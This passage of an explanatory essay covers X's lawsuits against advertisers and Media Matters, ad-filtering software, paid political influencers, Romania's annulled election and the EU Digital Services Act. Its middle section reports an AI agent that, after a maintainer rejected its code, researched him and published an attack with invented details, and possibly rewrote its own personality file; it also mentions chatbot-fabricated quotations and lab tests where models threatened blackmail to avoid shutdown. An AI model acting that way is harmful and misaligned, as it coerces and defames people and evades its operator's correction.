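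The WFA replied that its standards were voluntary, and the defendants said X hadn't said who agreed to a boycott, or when and where. The email shows that one company followed GARM's advice, but not that the others had promised to do the same. X also alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising in the last two months of 2022. Companies would leave at about the same time if they had secretly agreed to, but also if they had separately read the same news about Twitter.

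Boyle did not decide whether the advertisers had organised a group boycott, ruling that X would lose even if they had. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that this reading of the law is too narrow. According to Yun, members of a trade association who join forces to get better terms from a business they deal with harm it directly, whether or not any of its rivals is involved.

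Two Supreme Court decisions show why the advertisers' motive could matter. In 1982 the court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding civil rights. In 1990 it ruled against Washington lawyers who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. Musk has described the advertisers' withdrawal as political censorship, which makes it sound like the 1982 boycott, but X's lawyers argued in court that GARM's members were furthering their own economic interests, as the Washington lawyers were.

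### What the suits and investigations did to Media Matters

After the Texas lawsuit, X's subsidiaries sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore and threatened to sue in Britain, according to WBHM's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault*. Musk said X would also pursue "anyone funding that organization".

Officials also joined in. Stephen Miller, a Trump adviser who was then out of government, posted on X that fraud was a crime and that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri later demanded Media Matters' records. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, sent the group a 16-page demand for 20 categories of information, including its budgets, its editorial methods and the documents exchanged in its lawsuit with X. Before becoming the FTC's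 chairman, Andrew Ferguson had promised to investigate advertiser boycotts.

| Action against Media Matters | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| X's lawsuit in Texas | Still under way in the summer of 2026 |
| Lawsuits by X's subsidiaries abroad | A federal court in California issued a preliminary order against X's campaign of lawsuits |
| Texas investigation | A court blocked the demand in 2024, and an appeals court upheld that in May 2025 |
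| Missouri investigation | A court blocked the demand in August 2024. The state later dropped it, and its attorney general swore that the inquiry had found no violation of state law |
| FTC investigation | A court blocked the demand in August 2025. The FTC withdrew it in April 2026 and settled in May |

*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the ACLU of D.C., a civil liberties group that supported Media Matters in court, summarises most of these cases. Media Matters itself announced the settlement with the FTC. According to The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold*, the agency promised in the settlement never to send a similar demand and confirmed that Media Matters wasn't the target of any investigation.

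By then, legal costs had already weakened Media Matters. Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025) quotes a *New York Times* estimate of about $15 million in legal fees over 20 months. The *Times* investigation also found that the group had laid off staff, lost major donors and considered closing. Settlement talks failed after Musk's side demanded a full retraction, the group's assets and its dissolution, according to The Advocate. Fox News (2025) reports that the *Times* also found Media Matters had scaled back its criticism of Musk and the FTC.

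*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), an order by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, lists harms to Media Matters from the FTC's investigation of the group. Staff had described these harms in sworn statements, and the trial judge had accepted their account. Some partner organisations had stopped communicating with the group. It was struggling to keep staff and doing less research, and editors took extra care over any article that mentioned the FTC. It also held back from reporting on the limits that the FTC had set on two large advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG, as a condition of their merger.

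At that stage, the FTC didn't dispute these harms but called them self-inflicted. The judges rejected that argument and voted two to one against letting the agency enforce its demand while it appealed. They stressed that their decision was preliminary. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, thought Media Matters had offered only "sparse" evidence of an improper motive, according to PYMNTS.

Court orders against the officials haven't kept Media Matters' internal records from its opponents. *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the judge in X's Texas lawsuit ordered the group to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process. X thus obtained through a private lawsuit some of the kind of material that the FTC had sought. The same court later ordered X to hand over extremist posts that it had deleted, along with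 internal messages about them.

The FTC also investigated NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. NewsGuard gave the agency more than 40,000 pages of documents before it dropped the investigation in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers and AI developers, so pressure on it could affect both which sites earn money and which sources chatbots use.

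### Software that decides who earns money

Software placed an IBM advertisement next to a pro-Nazi post without anyone at X or IBM choosing to put it there. When someone opens a page or a feed, software typically auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second, and advertisers' own software places the bids. According to TechSpot, machine learning has made this faster but has also made it harder for companies to control where their advertisements appear. GARM existed largely because of that problem. The software is still in use after GARM's end, and each advertiser now has to choose its own filters or rely on a supplier's.

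The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of words that stops the software from bidding on any page that contains them. Suppose three advertisers bid $10, $8 and $5 to appear beside a news article in a common type of auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The publisher earns $8. If the $8 bidder's blocklist contains the word "shooting" and the article reports one, the same advertiser still wins but pays only $5. The publisher loses more than a third of its income from that space, even though the $8 bidder's advertisement would not have appeared there anyway. X, which also sells its space by auction, told the court that its prices plummeted when advertisers left.

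Blocklists don't distinguish between reports about violence and calls for it. In 2020, Newsworks, the marketing body for British newspapers, estimated that publishers would lose £50 million over three months because advertisers were blocking articles that mentioned the coronavirus. A year earlier, the software company CHEQ and an economist at the University of Baltimore had estimated that wrongly blocked articles cost American publishers $2.8 billion a year. Both organisations had an interest in a large figure, since Newsworks represents publishers and CHEQ sells an alternative to blocklists. But blocking does make reporting on wars and epidemics less profitable than reporting on holidays.

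On YouTube, a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) judges whether each video is suitable for advertisers. People can still watch videos that fail, but those videos earn little or nothing from advertisements. In 2019 a group of creators tested the classifier by uploading thousands of short videos with different titles. Videos with words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in the title often lost their advertisements, and got them back when the testers substituted "happy". YouTube denied having a list of such words, said its systems sometimes made mistakes and pointed to its appeals process. Both sides may have been right, because a classifier trained on past decisions can learn to penalise a word that nobody put on a list.

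Automated systems can also close accounts. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's software had flagged photographs a father had taken to show a doctor his young son's infection. Google closed the father's account, which held years of emails, contacts and photographs, and refused to restore it even after the police had found no crime. The case was not political, but a journalist whose videos, mail and advertising income all depend on one account could lose them all in the same way. A filter that wrongly closed one account in 100,000 would close 10,000 accounts on a service with a billion users.

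### Whether lost income changes what people publish

Studies of newspapers suggest that money influences coverage, though not everywhere. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) looked at how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Carmakers would like less coverage of recalls, but readers have good reason to want more. Newspapers published less about recalls by manufacturers that had regularly advertised with them over the previous two years, and the gap was larger for more serious recalls. Competition from other newspapers reduced the gap.

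In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) found a similar pattern when the advertiser was the state. They measured how much of four Argentine newspapers' front pages dealt with government corruption. In months when a newspaper received one standard deviation more government advertising, its coverage of the scandals fell by about a quarter of a front page. The government may have been rewarding newspapers that already gave the scandals less coverage, so the figure doesn't prove that the money changed editors' decisions.

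In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Reuter and Zitzewitz found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend investment funds that had advertised with them, but found no such link at the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Large newspapers with many advertisers and a reputation to protect can apparently resist pressure that smaller or more specialised publications can't.

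Many online creators have adapted by saying "unalive" instead of "kill", because they believe that software penalises the ordinary word. Others have found new sources of income. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (Hua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) found that 61% of the popular channels it studied had at some point used outside sources of money, such as donations or merchandise. Far-right and "manosphere" channels used them more than comparable channels did, which suggests that cutting off advertising is a weak way to silence speakers with devoted fans. It probably works better against a local newspaper, whose readers are less likely to buy merchandise.

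These studies measure what people publish, and none shows whether it changed readers' opinions. Media Matters cut its research even though it had donors. Legal bills are harder to absorb than lost advertising because they rise for as long as the opponent keeps the case going.

### Paying friendly voices

Money can also buy favourable speech. In April 2026, a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that draws on reporting by WIRED. The agency's client, the non-profit Build American AI, supplied sample scripts about China stealing American jobs. The agency wanted women who made family and lifestyle videos for left-of-centre audiences. Viewers would have seen a familiar person giving an opinion, with no sign that it was paid for.

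Build American AI gets its money from Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments from AI executives and investors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says it supports candidates who favour innovation, and in practice it has mostly opposed binding safety rules for AI. Unlike a super PAC, a non-profit such as Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors.

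Nobody has published a measurement of the videos' effect on viewers' opinions. But the choice of influencers was shrewd, since the experiment by Chmel and colleagues found mostly apolitical creators about as persuasive as political commentators. A single sponsored video would presumably have far less effect than the months of viewing in that experiment. Viewers who knew about the payment could also discount the message, as people do with other advertisements.

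The same political network is linked to a news site that relied heavily on AI. The Wire by Acutus published 94 articles from late December 2025 without naming any editors or owners, and detection software classed 69% of them as entirely machine-written. Such software makes mistakes, but the site's code also contained a button for generating drafts and an "AI interviewer" that emailed people under invented names. Tyler Johnston, who investigated the site for the publication Model Republic, traced it to consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network.

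One of the people it emailed was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. OpenAI separately subpoenaed Calvin during a dispute over its change into a for-profit company. The subpoena, a legal order delivered to his home by a sheriff's deputy, required him to hand over his communications about Musk and AI safety legislation. Calvin called the experience the most stressful period of his professional life. OpenAI described the subpoenas as a routine step in litigation.

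Leading the Future's network has also spent more than $4.4 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and then ran for Congress. Public First Action, an opposing group that received $20 million from Anthropic, has spent about $600,000 supporting Bores. It doesn't disclose all its donors either.

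## An AI agent's public attack on a software volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer who had turned down its code. The attack did not get the code accepted, but about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. It is unproven whether the agent acted on its own or somebody told it to attack him. One article that appears whenever somebody searches for a critic's name may be enough to damage the critic's reputation, without the lawyers and money that a lawsuit takes.

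### A rejected contribution

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project works in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change, and a maintainer accepts or closes the proposal. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the affair, that AI tools had recently brought the volunteers a surge of poor proposals. Matplotlib therefore required a human to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understood it.

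The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier that lets a language model work on a computer for days with little supervision. On GitHub, the agent proposed a small change to make Matplotlib faster.

Shambaugh had proposed the change himself in a task labelled "good first issue", which marks easy work for newcomers. He later explained that writing up and testing the idea had taken longer than making the change would have. He did it so that a beginner could practise on something useful and perhaps stay with the project, and he thought that effort would be wasted on an AI agent. He closed the agent's request. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

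The agent responded to the closure by linking to an article on its own blog, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time.

### What the agent published

The article, titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long. The agent wrote that Shambaugh had closed the request only because an AI had made it, and called this prejudice. It guessed at his motives, claiming that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It also searched his record on Matplotlib and listed his own changes to speed up the software as evidence of hypocrisy. It searched the web for personal information about him, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". Shambaugh says the agent presented invented details as fact.

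The complaint was partly accurate. Shambaugh had closed the request because of who sent it, before the maintainers decided that the change wasn't worth making. One reader of his blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on its merits. The agent had no evidence for its claims about his motives, but the accurate part of its complaint probably made them easier to believe.

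In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned. One lesson was "Research is weaponizable", meaning that a contributor's history could be used to show hypocrisy. Another was that blog posts leave a permanent record of bad behaviour. Together, these lessons describe a way to pressure someone who has said no by searching for material about them and publishing it permanently.

The agent then apologised, both in the GitHub discussion and on its blog, but it went on sending code to other projects.

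### Readers who saw one side

Shambaugh found that commenters generally sided with the agent when somebody had linked directly to its article, and were less likely to if they had read his account or the full discussion on GitHub. His estimate that a quarter of commenters sided with the agent is an impression from the comments he came across, and people who comment on a story aren't typical of those who read it. He didn't think the agent's supporters were foolish, because the article was emotionally compelling and checking every claim in it would have taken far more effort than reading it.

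A feed algorithm could therefore have changed the outcome without editing either text. The agent's article was provocative and dealt with a subject programmers disagree about, and posts like that attract replies. If a platform had shown the article widely and Shambaugh's answer hardly at all, more readers would have seen only the accusation.

### Invented quotations in Ars Technica

News organisations soon picked up the story. On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written or said. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI software from copying its pages, and he guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page.

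Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had produced the quotations. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, since the site had a reputation to protect and more than 1,300 people commented on its statement. He could not hold the agent accountable in the same way, because its article had no editor he could complain to and nobody knew at that point who was running the agent.

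Ars Technica's correction notice said the story hadn't met its standards but didn't give the specific reason, which led some readers to conclude that the attack on Shambaugh had never happened. He asked the site to restore the text and explain what had been wrong with it.

### The person behind the agent

The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's files. It switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Scheduled tasks prompted it to look for projects, write code, submit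 it and check for replies.

The operator claimed to have given the agent very little guidance, mostly short messages such as "Respond how you want", and to have neither asked for the article nor read it before publication. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, but didn't explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the article appeared.

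The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions and not be intimidated by people or other AIs. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training and no instruction to attack anyone.

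OpenClaw also lets an agent edit this file. The operator couldn't say which model had added or changed some lines, including the one about not standing down. The operator suspected that the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If so, the agent may have written some of the instructions that made it aggressive.

### How much the agent decided

There are three possible explanations for the attack. The operator may have ordered the article, or may have written an aggressive personality for the agent and left it to act on that. The agent may also have made its own personality more aggressive and then acted on it.

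Shambaugh's best evidence for autonomy is a record of the agent's activity on GitHub. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article 8 hours in. No one person could have typed for that long, so software must have done most of the work. But the operator could still have ordered the article, because an agent on a schedule would have produced the same pattern after a single message telling it to retaliate.

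The agent's own statements are even less useful. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to be strong evidence.

Several people doubted the story from the beginning. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that nobody could tell from the available information whether an agent had acted autonomously or a person was pretending to be one. When the security expert Bruce Schneier shared the story in *Malicious AI* (2026), a reader objected that without the prompt there was no evidence that the agent had acted unsupervised. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, uses the word "allegedly" in its entry *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

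Shambaugh argued that the ChatGPT and Claude websites would refuse to write such an article, so it mattered that the agent had written one, even if a person had told it to. A commenter on his blog replied that nobody would have asked outright for a smear, but someone could have asked for an emotional response to discrimination, which sounds harmless.

The operator's statement, published after most of these objections, supports the second or third account. It also helps the operator, who bears less blame if the software attacked on its own. But the personality file makes the operator look reckless, and someone inventing an excuse might have published a milder file. Shambaugh believes the claim that nobody planned the article. He notes that in laboratory tests at Anthropic in 2025, models threatened to expose extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down, in scenarios that the company called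 contrived and extremely unlikely.

Dated copies of the personality file and a log of the operator's messages could have settled the question. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator has since deleted the virtual machine and the private server. This probably destroyed the best evidence.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether a person ordered the attack, because either way it took little effort and was hard to trace. But it does matter for prevention. The threat of being identified and punished could deter someone who orders an attack, but it would do less to stop an operator who doesn't expect one. In that case, it would help more if OpenClaw made agents ask permission before publishing anything about a named person.

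### Why the attack failed

The agent was trying to get Matplotlib to accept its code, and publishing an article about one maintainer was a poor way to do that. The rule was the project's, so shaming Shambaugh couldn't remove it. He was also a volunteer, so he had no advertisers the agent could scare away.

The dispute had taken place in public, so anyone who doubted the article could open the GitHub discussion, read the reasons for the closure and see who had said what. If the accusation had been about something that happened in private, readers would have had only one person's word against the agent's.

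Shambaugh also describes himself as unusually well prepared. He knew the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to fear that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He understood how OpenClaw worked. He had been cautious for years, posting carefully under his own name and having his details removed from the sites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, so the agent could find little about him. He also had several free hours that day to start writing a reply, which many programmers and journalists read.

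### Targets with less protection

Shambaugh worried most about AI systems reading the article. A person who found it would probably ask him about it or look up the discussion, but a chatbot reviewing his job application for an employer might report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* points out that recruiters already use AI tools to search the web for information about candidates, and that these tools are built for speed. Applicants who lose a job this way may never learn why, much as people may never learn that a platform has demoted their posts.

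Suppose ten employers each use such a tool, and each tool has a one in four chance of treating the article as true. If the tools' results are independent, the chance that at least one treats it as true is about 94%. If all ten run on the same model, they will probably produce the same result. The applicant then has a three in four chance of being marked down by no employer and a one in four chance of being marked down by all ten.

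Nobody has measured how likely this is. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. He credited the AI companies' self-regulation, but two of his readers pointed out that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue, so Claude probably stopped when it reached one of those pages. A recruiter's tool might also stop there, or it might read only the article.

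If an operator ran 100 agents, each publishing one article a day about a different person, and each target needed three hours to reply, the targets would together spend 300 hours a day defending themselves. If all 100 agents wrote about one person, readers might mistake the articles for independent complaints, as they might with a network of fake accounts. Shambaugh also expects attacks that use real or invented secrets, and points out that some people would pay to keep even a false accusation from their families.

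He has called for rules that would make AI agents identifiable, make their operators traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce both. Such rules would be hard to apply to OpenClaw because it runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, some of them using models that no company controls. Setting up an agent also requires no proof of identity.

In November 2026 the Cornell researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment, and linked to Shambaugh's post. Matias expects both accidental and deliberate cases to become more common. Cases like Shambaugh's are the easiest to collect, because he recognised what had happened and had readers to tell. A target who thinks an angry stranger wrote the article, or who never finds it, wouldn't report an AI agent.

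## Romania's annulled election and the EU's rules for feeds

Shambaugh asked for rules that platforms would have to enforce. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 already sets rules for feeds, and a Romanian election soon tested them. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, partly because of a campaign on TikTok. Two years later, nobody has shown how many votes that campaign won, and the European Commission, which enforces the DSA on the largest platforms, hasn't decided whether TikTok broke the law.

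### From the first round to the annulment

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who wanted to end all support for Ukraine, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. DW reported that his support had earlier been in single digits. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the interior ministry and the intelligence services. International IDEA's *Romania* (2024) records that the Court annulled the whole election on its own initiative on 6 December, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff.

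The intelligence services had found more than 25,000 TikTok accounts that were opened years earlier but started posting two weeks before the vote, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*. They also reported that one account had paid influencers $381,000 to promote Georgescu, who had declared a campaign budget of zero. Politico read the services' notes as strongly hinting at Russian involvement without stating it directly, according to Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*.

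*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) sets out the Court's reasons. Videos promoting Georgescu lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising, and his declared budget contradicted the intelligence notes. The Court also held that his campaign had misinformed voters and misused the platforms' algorithms, and that the platforms had given him preferential treatment. The last two claims differ because outsiders can use fake engagement to push a candidate up a feed without any change to the company's own settings. The evidence published since then concerns outsiders.

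### Who ran the campaign

TikTok has confirmed in a report that fake accounts promoted Georgescu. The company removed three Romanian networks in December 2024, according to VSquare. One had 27,217 accounts and promoted both Georgescu and AUR, a nationalist party. It had only 70,800 followers, or fewer than three per account, and worked mainly by posting comments. A supplier of fake engagement operated the network, but it is unclear who paid for it and how much of the activity came before the vote.

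Some of the money may have come from Georgescu's opponents. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) describes a report by the investigative site Snoop.ro that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping him. About 130 influencers made videos about the qualities a future president should have. Somebody changed the campaign's hashtag from "balance and seriousness" to "balance and uprightness", and Georgescu's supporters used the new one. The videos got 2.4 million views, according to *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* (bne IntelliNews). If the videos didn't name a candidate, anyone could have turned them into advertisements for one by filling the comments with that person's name.

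Kensington Communication, the agency behind the campaign, denies promoting Georgescu. It says the hashtag was changed on the influencer platform FameUp without the agency's involvement, and it has filed a criminal complaint, according to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*.

The Russian connection is still disputed. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence" of Russian interference. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) found that the campaign was coordinated, with Telegram as its unofficial command hub, but supporters can coordinate without a foreign state's involvement. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* reports that Georgescu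 has since been arrested for fraud, though the arrest doesn't show that the TikTok campaign won him votes.

Georgescu finished 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu. To put him in the runoff, the campaign would have had to supply about one in six of his votes, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. But Ciolacu missed second place by only about 2,700 votes, so even a tiny effect could have changed whom Georgescu faced.

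### Whether the annulment did more harm

The ruling threw out more than 9 million votes, four days after the same judges had let them stand. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it "extreme and deeply concerning". In February 2025 the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, argued that a democracy wasn't very strong to begin with if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy it.

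The Venice Commission, a group of legal experts that advises the Council of Europe, published a report on annulled elections in January 2025. It didn't judge the Romanian ruling, but it set out conditions for any court that wants to annul an election:

- The irregularities must raise genuine and objective doubts about the result, though the court needn't prove that they changed it.
- The court must name the violations and the evidence, and can't rely on classified intelligence alone.
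- The candidates affected must have a chance to respond, even if the court acts on its own initiative.
- Annulling the result must do less harm than accepting it with its flaws.

*Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes that the annulment violated several democratic standards. The rule about secret evidence is harder to apply because Iohannis had published the notes two days before the ruling. But the notes contained the services' conclusions, which outsiders couldn't easily check.

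Courts have annulled elections before, usually over problems in the voting or counting. In 2016 Austria's constitutional court cancelled a presidential runoff because officials had mishandled postal votes and early results had leaked onto social media. *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control* (Grabenwarter, 2026) compares that case with Romania's. A court can count mishandled ballots but has no way to count the votes that a feed changed. The Venice Commission accepts this difficulty but still wants judges to be able to annul elections in extreme cases, because campaign rules would otherwise lose their force.

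The electoral authority barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, AUR's leader, won the first round with 41%, up from the 37% he and Georgescu won together in November 2024. He then lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest. Support for nationalist candidates had not shrunk after TikTok removed the fake accounts. Most of that support may have been genuine all along, or anger at the annulment may have replaced any support the campaign had added.

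### Four phones during the rerun

In EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026), the Romanian digital rights group ApTI describes testing what feeds showed people during the 2025 campaign. The researchers opened four new accounts on phones reset to factory settings, with GPS and Wi-Fi switched off. Three accounts belonged to supposed adults and followed only the candidates' official accounts. The fourth belonged to a supposed minor and followed only educational and gaming content. None posted, liked or shared anything.

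Facebook, Instagram and TikTok showed the adult accounts about as much political content from strangers as from the candidates they followed. Romanian law bans campaigning in a silence period around the vote, but the amount of political content didn't fall during it, and in some feeds its share rose. In the minor's TikTok feed, 80% of posts in that period were political.

ApTI analysed thousands of posts, but they came from the feeds of four accounts, and the 80% figure comes from only one. The adult results are less surprising than they sound, because an account that follows only politicians gives the software nothing else to base its recommendations on. The minor's feed is harder to explain, though a new account may see whatever is popular, which in an election week is often politics. The test shows that TikTok could fill a young user's feed with politics while campaigning was illegal,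 but not how often this happened or whether it helped one candidate or changed anyone's vote.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Five of its duties bear directly on who gets heard:

- *Ranking criteria.* Platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count more than others.
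- *A feed without profiling.* The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user.
- *Risk assessment.* Every year they must assess the risks their services create, including harm to elections, public debate and freedom of expression, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check the work.
- *Data access.* They must give approved researchers data for studying those risks.
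- *Reasons.* A platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or its own rules must tell the author why.

ApTI describes the second duty as a right to a chronological feed, but the law also allows other feeds that avoid profiling, such as one showing the most popular videos in a country. A network of fake accounts can manipulate popularity. Users must also be able to keep the alternative feed once they choose it. According to ApTI, a court in Amsterdam has ruled that Meta must honour users' preference for a chronological feed. In the experiments in the United States, moving people to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political views, so this duty probably does more to protect users' choice than to change their opinions.

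The duty to explain ranking criteria wouldn't by itself expose a multiplier on one account, because a company can describe its main criteria accurately and leave out an exception. Access to detailed enough data could expose it, by letting researchers look for accounts whose reach the general rules don't explain.

### Where the cases against TikTok and X stand

The Commission opened its case about TikTok and elections on 17 December 2024, eleven days after the annulment. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated manipulation of its recommender system, and how it handles paid political content. It is also examining whether TikTok took account of Romania's language and regional conditions, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024).

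In October 2026 the case was still open. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Romanian journalists that evidence from every later European election was being added to it, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. The law sets no deadline for closing it. In January, two Romanian members of the European Parliament had called the pace "unacceptably slow", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

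| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| TikTok and elections | Open, with no finding |
| TikTok's "For You" feed and mental health | Preliminary finding of a breach, 6 November 2026 |
| TikTok's data access for researchers | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| TikTok's advertising transparency | Closed in December 2025 after binding commitments |
| X's blue checkmark, advertising database and data access | €120 million fine in December 2025, which X is challenging in court |
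| X's recommender systems | Open since December 2023, extended in January 2026 |
| Grok's functions on X | Open since January 2026 |

The finding about TikTok's "For You" feed could still affect politics. The Commission thinks the software gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want. Its suggested remedies include switching off viewing time as a signal, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. That would change how all videos spread, including political ones. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate".

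In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for opening its data and advertising records, although the board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient. X has six months to carry it out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X's fine did not concern whom its feed promotes. The older investigation covers the feed, and now includes X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok, according to CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026).

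Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three yearly risk assessments X has filed covered Grok, although people use it inside X every day. The assessments would therefore not have examined a slant like the one on abortion that the audit of Grok's "Explain this post" button found. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their services to assess.

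By December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies (X and the Chinese online shops Temu and AliExpress), according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission tells critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court.

### The free-speech objection

The US government regards the DSA as a form of censorship. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to support X's attempt to have its fine annulled and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach", according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

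The objection doesn't depend on the Commission having bad intentions. The phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague and could cover a lot of lawful speech, and the fine for failing to reduce those effects can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Platforms must also reduce risks to freedom of expression, so a company that demotes too much lawful speech could face the same fine. But if officials complain more often about posts that stay up than about posts that lose reach, a cautious company would have reason to demote anything officials might object to. Future officials would also inherit this power, whatever their intentions.

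Two Supreme Court cases from 2024 show how American law treats this problem. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users argued that the Biden administration had pressed platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and elections. One of the five was Jay Bhattacharya, whose account Twitter had put on its "Trends Blacklist". The Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It found that the platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts, and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that particular officials had caused particular restrictions. Users who suspect government pressure face the same difficulty as researchers who suspect a hidden multiplier, because the result they can see is the same whether or not they are right.

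*Moody v. NetChoice* was about laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. Texas, for example, barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a company that selects and orders posts by its own standards is exercising free speech, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state can't override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers. The majority didn't decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that the same protection would apply if a company handed these decisions to an AI.

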